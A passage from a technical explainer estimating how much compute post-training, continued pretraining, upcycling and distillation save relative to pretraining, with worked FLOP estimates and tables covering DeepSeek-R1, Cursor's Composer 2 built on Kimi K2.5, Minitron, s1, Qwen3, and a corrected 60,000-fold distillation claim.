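The share is much smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours. R1-Zero trained for about 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, and the attempts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. If they averaged 6,000 tokens, the model wrote about 32 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, the run took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of V3's pretraining, but it used 3.6% of V3's chip-hours. The chips did useful arithmetic at roughly a tenth of their pretraining speed because generating text uses them inefficiently. Converting R1's 147,000 chip-hours at the pretraining speed would give 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is probably several times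 too high.

### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, a developer takes a base model and goes on training it to predict text, but on a new collection, such as code or a language that the original data covered poorly. Developers usually mix in some general text so that the model doesn't forget what it knew. The compute is 6ND for the new tokens. Because N stays the same, the share of the original pretraining compute is the number of new tokens divided by the number of old ones:

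| Model | Starting model | New tokens | Original tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 5.7% |
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.5 trillion | 2 trillion | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5 | 5.5 trillion | 18 trillion | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | about 15 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 97% |

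At the bottom of the table, the developer has in effect trained the model twice.

Meta measured the saving for Code Llama by training an identical model on the same code from random weights. That model needed 500 billion tokens to reach a loss that Code Llama reached with about 240 billion fewer. Starting from Llama 2 therefore saved about half of the code training, or 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about an eighth of the roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP Meta had used to train Llama 2 7B. This comparison covers only code prediction, and Code Llama also kept abilities in ordinary language that the other model never had.

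Continued pretraining can also make later reinforcement learning work better. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team tested this by continuing the pretraining of a small Qwen model with three different amounts of compute, then running the same reinforcement learning on each version. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps.

### Composer 2, a product built on another company's weights

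Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, and users soon found references to Kimi in it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, said in a statement reposted by the software developer Willison (2026) that Kimi K2.5 is the foundation of Composer 2 and that Cursor uses it under a commercial partnership.

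It is less clear how much compute Cursor added. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's training. Cursor would then have added about three times the original compute, far above the one-third threshold at which EU guidelines treat a modified model as a new one. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so training it on 30.5 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. By Robinson's account, Cursor would have added 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 6N to 8N FLOP per token, that is enough for 70–90 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Moonshot used over both of its pretraining stages.

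That many tokens is hard to believe for a model that specialises in code. The claim is more plausible if Robinson meant chip-hours or money. If Cursor's chips spent most of those hours on reinforcement learning, and ran at a tenth of pretraining speed, as DeepSeek's did, Cursor's share of the FLOP could be closer to a quarter than to three quarters. The two companies' hours are also hard to compare because they used different chips and number formats.

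The technical report does make a large effort plausible. Cursor continued pretraining on mostly code, lengthened the model's window to 256,000 tokens, fine-tuned it briefly, and then ran reinforcement learning on clusters in several regions. It trained the model with the same tools that Cursor's users have. The gains were largest on the test most like that training:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
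|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

On the last of these, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with its own test software, which would leave almost no gain. Cursor built its own benchmark from its engineers' real coding sessions. The large gain there is valuable to Cursor's customers, but the model may not have improved as much at other tasks.

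Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, building on the same Kimi checkpoint. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, almost six times the base model's share.

### Starting a larger model from a smaller one

A developer who wants a larger model can build it from a smaller one. One way is upcycling, which turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. The developer copies a layer's feed-forward block several times, makes each copy an expert, adds a router with random weights, and continues training. The experts start out identical and become different as the router sends them different tokens.

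Komatsuzaki and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). After extra training that used about half of the dense model's original compute, their upcycled models clearly outperformed the dense ones. They also outperformed mixtures of experts trained from random weights with as much compute as the dense model's whole pretraining. Those mixtures needed about 120% of that compute to catch up.

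*OLMoE* (2024) reported a less favourable result for upcycling. Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a dense model with about a billion parameters that had been trained on 2 trillion tokens. An equivalent mixture of experts that started from random weights caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the dense model, and then overtook it. The small dense model had trained on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, so its weights may have become harder to change, as Hernandez and colleagues found with Python. Upcycling also restricts the new model to a design compatible with the old one's.

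Upcycling is a good choice when a developer's remaining compute budget is small compared with the compute used to train the dense model. If the budget is as large as the original one, training from scratch may well produce a better model.

Developers can also add layers to an existing model. For SOLAR 10.7B, the Korean company Upstage took two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model. It then continued pretraining to recover the performance lost in joining them. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues instead trained a shallow model briefly and stacked copies of it. Their 7-billion-parameter model needed 194 billion tokens, 35% fewer than the 300 billion needed to reach the same loss from random weights.

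These savings are modest next to the 20-fold saving for R1, because a larger model still has to learn to use its new parameters.

### How much capability post-training adds

R1's scores show how uneven the gains can be. DeepSeek compared it with the finished version of V3, which had already learned some reasoning from the R1 series:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
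| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

With 5% more chip-hours, DeepSeek doubled its model's score in competition mathematics but gained much less in software engineering, for which it had little reinforcement learning data.

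Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed measuring such gains by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023). They surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tool use, choosing among several answers and training on generated data. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Where fine-tuning was necessary, it typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

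The measured gain depends heavily on the test. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had trained both sizes of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so on this test the gain was equivalent to about 135 times as much training compute. But the small model knew less than the large one, and its advantage was mostly in doing what people asked.

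Figures from late 2026 allow a similar comparison for reasoning models. OpenAI published the pretraining losses, and Anthropic's Kaplan set them beside capability scores. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes that the scores come from Anthropic's internal index. They are therefore one competitor's measurement of another's models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
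|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise have nearly the same text-prediction loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126 on its own capability index and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162. If the two indexes have similar scales, 22 points is more than half of the frontier's progress in those three years. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

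GPT-4.5 also gives a way to convert the 22 points into compute. It scores 10 points more than GPT-4o, mainly because of more pretraining. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts its increase in compute at tenfold. At that rate, 22 points would correspond to 10^2.2, or about 160 times the compute. If GPT-4.5 took only three times as much compute as GPT-4o, they would correspond to about 11 times. The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training can replace nine tenths of pretraining. The higher figure is probably too high, because GPT-4.5 seems to have gained less from its compute than OpenAI hoped.

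Part of o3's lead also comes from the computation it does while answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list this as a main source of recent gains, especially on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. It lets the developer spend less on training but makes each answer more expensive for users.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

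Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at using abilities it already has. If the second view is right, a developer can't make up for a weak base model with more post-training.

Researchers usually test whether a base model could already solve a problem by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A base model that solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60% per attempt, the model becomes much more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

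In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but worse when given many. Training had made the models favour solutions they could already find, and left them unable to find some others. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) provides indirect support for this view. Schulman and colleagues found that even a rank-1 low-rank adapter could match full training in reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning stores little new information in the weights.

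R1-Zero's behaviour fits this view too. During training, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, and it checked its work more often. V3's base model was trained on plenty of text in which people check their work this way.

Other experiments suggest instead that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Cursor reports that both the average score and the best score among K attempts rose throughout Composer 2's reinforcement learning. It concludes that the training did more than reweight solutions the model could already produce. This evidence would be stronger if K were in the hundreds,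 where Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up.

The results are compatible if short runs mostly make a model more reliable, while long runs on unfamiliar tasks also add some ability. Even with long runs, the base model matters a great deal. After DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024, while R1-Zero, which started from the much larger V3, scored 78%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, likewise argues that most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining.

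### Why the saving shrinks

Suppose a base model took B to train and a developer adds P. Training everything from scratch would take B + P, so having the weights reduces the developer's compute by a factor of 1 + B/P. The factor is large while P is small, and approaches 1 as P grows:

| Case | Added compute as a share of the base | Saving from having the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | 1.3% | 76-fold |
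| DeepSeek-R1, in chip-hours | 5.3% | 20-fold |
| Epoch AI's example of reasoning training | 10% | 11-fold |
| Post-training equal to pretraining | 100% | 2-fold |
| Composer 2, on Cursor's figure | 300% | 1.3-fold |
| Composer 2.5, on the reported figure | 570% | 1.2-fold |

At the end of 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, about twice R1's share.

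Reinforcement learning also takes more compute as tasks get longer. Checking only whether an answer is right provides at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas pretraining provides a correction for every token. When R1-Zero's attempts grew from 500 tokens to 9,000, the model had to generate 18 times as much text for each bit. An agent that works for hours before anyone can check the result has to generate far more text per bit.

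The returns diminish as well. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) and found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

R_0 is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain by ten times C_mid, and another tenfold increase in compute raises that only to 99%. To go further, the developer has to raise the ceiling with a better training method, new tasks or a stronger base model.

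A stronger base model usually takes more pretraining, so a developer that reaches this point has less reason to keep using someone else's weights. Based on the reported figure for Composer 2.5, training a base like Kimi K2.5 from scratch would have added only about 18% to Cursor's compute, assuming Cursor already knew how.

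## How does distillation work, and how much compute does it save?

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Teaching a pretrained student to reason by distillation can take less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it, and on small models it works better than reinforcement learning. But pretraining the student and training the teacher also take compute. The largest published saving, 60,000-fold, falls to less than threefold if the count includes the student's pretraining, and disappears if it also includes all of the teacher's compute.

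### The three forms

A developer can train the student on the teacher's probabilities, on text the teacher generated, or on the teacher's evaluation of text the student generated.

Ordinary pretraining looks only at the probability p that the student gives to the token x that actually comes next:

L_text = −log p(x)

To match the teacher's probabilities, the developer runs the teacher over the same text and compares the two models' whole lists of next-token probabilities:

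L_match = Σ q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Developers often combine both losses, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_match

Training on text the teacher generated is simpler. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the answers using L_text. This requires only the teacher's answers, so it also works when the teacher is a closed model.

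In on-policy distillation, the student answers the prompt itself. The teacher then reads the answer and gives its own probabilities at each token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the loss with the two models swapped:

L_on-policy = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers. This fixes a weakness of training on the teacher's text, which contains few of the mistakes a weaker model makes. If a student trained on that text makes an error in the third step of a long solution, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on. With on-policy distillation, the teacher's predictions can train the student to continue after such errors. The loss is highest where the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low probability.

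For each token, training the student takes 6N_S FLOP and running the teacher's forward pass takes 2N_T FLOP, where N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's active parameter counts. On-policy distillation adds 2N_S FLOP per token because the student also writes the answer. The teacher can read a finished answer all at once but has to write its own one token at a time, so grading the student's answer usually takes fewer chip-hours than writing one with the same number of FLOP.

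### Why probabilities carry more information than text

Suppose a sentence begins "Take the tablets with", and the teacher model gives the next word a 55% chance of being "water", 30% "food" and 5% "milk". The teacher's text shows the student only one next word, while the probabilities show how likely each of the three is and that thousands of other words are unlikely. To estimate the 30% for "food" to within about one percentage point from text alone, the student would need about 2,100 continuations of the same sentence.

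With enough samples, a student trained on the teacher's text would learn the teacher's probabilities. But text is a noisier signal than the probabilities themselves, so the student needs more tokens, and therefore more compute, to learn as much.

Probabilities are harder to get, though, because the developer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that returns probabilities. The student also normally has to divide text into the same tokens as the teacher. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 256,000 terabytes. Developers can instead store probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, or run the teacher alongside the student and store none.

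### Reasoning traces, summaries and final answers

Depending on the model, a developer who gets only text may see the full reasoning before an answer, a summary of that reasoning, or the answer alone.

A student model of a given size learns the most when it is trained on the teacher's full reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-235B answer 1.3 million prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and trained students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set of responses. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on full reasoning scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, compared with 53.6% for a 14-billion-parameter student trained on answers alone.

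The reasoning is also 5 to 20 times as long as the answer, and training on it takes proportionally more compute. At equal compute, training a larger student on plain answers was usually better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning while using a fifth of the training compute. Training on reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Training on answers first, then on reasoning for the last quarter of the data, captured most of the gain from reasoning.

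Leading developers now hide their models' full reasoning or replace it with summaries, partly to make distillation harder, but this offers limited protection. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on summaries from commercial frontier models still gained some of those models' ability. The paper also describes a method that trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers, then trains the student on the reconstruction.

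### How much a student saves when it starts from random weights

Several developers, including Apple and Google (for Gemma), have used probability matching in pretraining. Controlled experiments suggest that it saves a modest amount of compute.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text. Each teacher then taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens. Without a teacher, this student averaged 40.1% on 15 tests. The best teachers raised that to about 41.8%. Ordinary training reached 41.9% with 80 billion tokens, so using one of the best teachers helped about as much as training on 1.6 times as much text. Measured by how well the student predicted text, the benefit was equivalent to 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text.

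Running the teacher uses up much of that gain. A teacher as large as the student adds a third to the compute, which leaves a saving of about 1.2-fold. A teacher with 8 billion parameters adds more than one and a half times the student's own training compute, so the developer would do better to train the student for longer without a teacher. The teacher adds less compute per student if the developer stores its probabilities and reuses them for many students.

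One of the two best teachers was the same size as the student and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. It scored 43.2%, higher than any student distilled from it in this experiment, so a developer who had to train that teacher first would have done better to use it than to distill a student from it.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* reaches the same conclusion more generally. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. It was accurate to about 1%. According to the formula:

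- If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives a better student for the same total compute.
- If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is better up to a certain amount of student compute, which is higher for larger students.
- Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. With enough data a student can learn directly from the text, and a teacher's errors only hold it back.

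Improving the teacher also stops helping at some point. The teacher's probabilities become harder for the student to imitate, and eventually the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. In Lu and Liu's experiment, a teacher with 8 billion parameters raised the student's test scores by 4.3% after training on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% after 300 billion.

The two studies disagree about how to choose a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's loss mattered, not the teacher's size. Lu and Liu found the same when they tested students on the kind of text the students had trained on. On other text and on exam questions, however, smaller teachers with a higher loss sometimes produced better students, so a developer who cares about performance on those tests can't choose a teacher by loss alone.

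The capacity gap also appears when students train on written reasoning, according to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), which adds that earlier studies hadn't examined how much the gap matters under realistic conditions. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites evidence that a teacher helps most when it reasons in a way that suits the student and can teach the student something new.

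### Pruning followed by distillation

The savings are much larger when the student starts with some of the teacher's weights. The best-known early example is DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face made in 2019 from BERT, Google's model for interpreting text. Hugging Face took every second layer of BERT and trained the result to match BERT's probabilities. The student had 40% fewer parameters and kept 97% of BERT's performance on a standard set of language tests. Training it probably took more than the commonly quoted figure of about 3% of BERT's compute. Hugging Face reported about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours, and Google had used about 1,500 chip-hours, on different chips, for the matching version of BERT.

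Nvidia uses a similar method for its Minitron models. It removes the least important layers from a large model, or makes every layer narrower, and then distils the original into what is left. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes a family of models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, of which Nvidia trained only the largest from scratch. Each smaller model needed 40 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. Compute for the whole family fell only 1.8-fold, because the largest model accounts for more than half of it and must still be trained in full.

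Nvidia later applied the method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) lists 94 billion tokens for the resulting 4-billion-parameter model, against 15 trillion for its teacher. Nvidia didn't have Meta's training data, so it first trained the teacher further on its own data. *UniComp* (2026) puts this step at another 100 billion tokens. The costs are then:

| Part of the work | Compute (FLOP) |
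|---|---|
| Adapting the 8-billion-parameter teacher | 4.8 × 10^21 |
| Running the teacher during distillation | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Training the 4-billion-parameter student | 2.3 × 10^21 |
| Total | 8.6 × 10^21 |
| Training a model of the student's size on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^23 |

The saving is about 42-fold, and more than half of the remaining compute goes to adapting the teacher. Most of the saving must come from the inherited weights, since matching the teacher's probabilities alone saved less than twofold in Lu and Liu's experiment.

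Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues got several models from one distillation in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025). They removed about half the layers of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which left 2.7 billion. They then distilled the original into this smaller model with 2.1 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Without any more training, they could put the original layers back a few at a time to get models of intermediate sizes, which performed about as well as models distilled separately. This failed when the smaller model started from random weights.

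### What DeepSeek-R1 could teach smaller models

After making R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1 itself, and didn't follow this with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
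| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but much lower in science and programming, so the mathematics score alone would wrongly suggest that it is the better model.

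DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model did much worse than the distilled one on all three tests, scoring 47.0% in competition mathematics, 55.0% in science and 40.2% in programming.

Distillation probably also took less compute. Training this student on two or three passes over the 4.3 billion tokens of examples takes 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,200–1,700 GPU-hours at Meta's speed. The reinforcement learning used 512 attempts per step. If each attempt averaged 6,000 tokens, as assumed earlier for R1-Zero, the run took about 10^22 FLOP, four to six times as much as distillation. The gap in chip-hours would be wider because generating text is slow. This comparison leaves out the teacher, which DeepSeek had already trained.

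### A thousand examples

A developer may need far fewer than 800,000 examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models answer them. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long reasoning.

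Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about seven GPU-hours, or $21 at $3 an hour. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised the score to 56.7%. The teacher model scored 60.0%. AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers.

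At Meta's speed, seven GPU-hours is about 10^19 FLOP. Pretraining the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 350,000 times as much. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the Qwen model must have already known most of what it needed. It mainly learned to work through a problem at length and check its steps. Training on the Gemini solutions worked even though the researchers found that only 53.6% of them were correct.

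A thousand examples chosen at random gave a much worse model than the selected thousand, while training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the selected set. R1's student with the same number of parameters trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 72.6%, so more data from a different teacher did help. Nobody had shown whether a thousand examples could be enough to reach that score.

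### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

Alibaba ran a closer comparison for its Qwen3 models. It took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on text from larger Qwen models, and continued either with reinforcement learning or with on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the results:

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, any of 64 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | GPU-hours |
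|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave the better model for a tenth of the GPU-hours, probably because the teacher corrects every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. Distillation also raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, which reinforcement learning left unchanged. That gain was only 3.3 points, or one AIME problem, and on the 2025 exam the same measure rose from 83.3% to 86.7%, again one problem. Still, the result fits the view that short reinforcement learning runs mostly make a model more reliable, while a teacher can show it solutions it wouldn't have found.

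Alibaba has kept using this approach for its small models that handle text and images. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), these models first learn basic reasoning by training on the teachers' answers. They then generate their own answers and train to match the teacher's probabilities.

The advantage doesn't last through a long run. Wang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation improved their students quickly, but the gains then levelled off and performance sometimes fell, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving the model. Adding the two losses together also led to a decline later in training. Their method uses rewards, as in reinforcement learning, but in successful attempts only, it gives more weight to the tokens the teacher prefers. It raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's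 average score across mathematical tests from 46.3 to 59.0, three points higher than on-policy distillation.

### The 60,000-fold claim

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute used for two models with similar scores on AIME 2024. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from R1-0528, an updated R1, scored 86%, and Qwen3-235B scored 85.7%. The paper estimates 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP for the distilled model and 5.08 × 10^25 for Qwen3-235B, and concludes that the larger model took nearly 60,000 times as much compute.

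The figure for Qwen3-235B is too high. It counts all 235 billion parameters, but the model is a mixture of experts with only 22 billion active for each token. Training it on 36 trillion tokens took:

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This reduces the advantage from 60,000-fold to about 5,600-fold.

The figure for the distilled model covers only the distillation. Before DeepSeek started, Alibaba had pretrained the student on 36 trillion tokens as well:

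6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Wani and colleagues calculate this number themselves, but treat it as the compute needed for the alternative to distillation. Their distilled 8-billion-parameter model needed all of the ordinary model's training plus another 0.05%, yet they say that distilling it is over 2,000 times as efficient as training the ordinary one from scratch. The ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, is also an imperfect example of training without a teacher, because Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones.

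Adding the teacher removes what is left of the advantage. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP:

| What the figure for the distilled model includes | Distilled model (FLOP) | Qwen3-235B (FLOP) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only, as published | 8.5 × 10^20 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 60,000-fold |
| Distillation only, with active parameters for Qwen3-235B | 8.5 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5,600-fold |
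| Also the student's pretraining | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.7-fold |
| Also the teacher's pretraining | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | None |

Wani and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean the distilled model took almost one and a half times as much compute as Qwen3-235B.

Their estimate for the distillation itself is about right, partly because two errors offset each other. They assumed 750 tokens per example, which is too low, since R1's original dataset averaged 5,355 and DeepSeek trained on it more than once. But they overestimated the compute for each token the teacher generated by counting all 685 billion of its parameters instead of the 37 billion that are active. If the updated dataset was like the original, the corrected total is 7–9 × 10^20 FLOP, excluding the compute used to generate wrong solutions that DeepSeek discarded.

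The two models are also equal only in competition mathematics. On GPQA, a science benchmark, the distilled model scored 61.1% and Qwen3-235B scored 71.1%. The ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 62% on GPQA and 76% on AIME, the mathematics benchmark, so DeepSeek's distillation raised the mathematics score by ten points but did not improve the science score.

For a developer who can download both the student and the teacher, 5,600-fold is still a fair comparison of marginal compute. The distillation would take about 600 GPU-hours and cost less than $2,000. If neither of those models existed, producing the distilled model would also require the compute to train them.

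### Sharing the teacher's compute among students

The full compute behind a distilled model has three parts:

C = C_S + 2 × N_T × D + C_T / K

C_S is the compute used for all of the student's training, including pretraining its base model. N_T is the teacher's number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens it generates or processes for the student. C_T is the compute used to train the teacher, and K is the number of students it is divided among. If several students are trained on the same stored outputs, the middle term can be divided among them too.

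For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pretraining the student (C_S) takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, generating the teacher's text takes about 3 × 10^20, and training the teacher (C_T) takes 3.3 × 10^24. With only one student, the total is 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If two students split the teacher's training compute equally, the total falls to 3.4 × 10^24 each, which is less than Qwen3-235B took. If it were split among six students, the number in the original R1 release, each student's share would be 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Qwen3 student's total would be 2.3 × 10^24. With a hundred students, nearly all of the total would be the student's own pretraining.

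The right value of K depends on the purpose of the estimate. DeepSeek built R1 as a product and would have trained it even without any students, so using it as a teacher added no training compute for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues handle this with two weights between 0 and 1, one for the compute used to run the teacher and one for the compute used to train it, and set the second to zero when the teacher already exists. For a country or company starting from nothing, K should be the number of students it plans to train.

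Distillation can save only so much compute, because C can't fall below C_S in the formula even if the teacher adds no compute. A broadly capable student still needs a well-trained base model, whether its developer pretrains one or starts from someone else's weights.

### How far the gains depend on the student

The base model's quality matters at least as much as its size. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 70-billion-parameter Llama student on the same examples, and the Qwen student scored higher in competition mathematics. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, may have had more mathematics in its pretraining data.

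Very small students can lose ability. When Boizard and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning, it scored 8.2% on general open-ended questions, compared with 31.8% when the same model was trained on plain answers to mathematical questions. With 14 billion parameters, the difference was only 1.6 points. Incorrect reasoning was also up to twice as long as correct reasoning, so a weak student can use more compute on a question and still get it wrong.

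Knowledge is probably harder to transfer than a way of solving problems. A few hundred thousand solutions contain only a tiny part of what a teacher knows, and a student can't recall facts that were in neither its pretraining data nor the teacher's examples. The mathematics results therefore overstate how much a student can learn from its teacher.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

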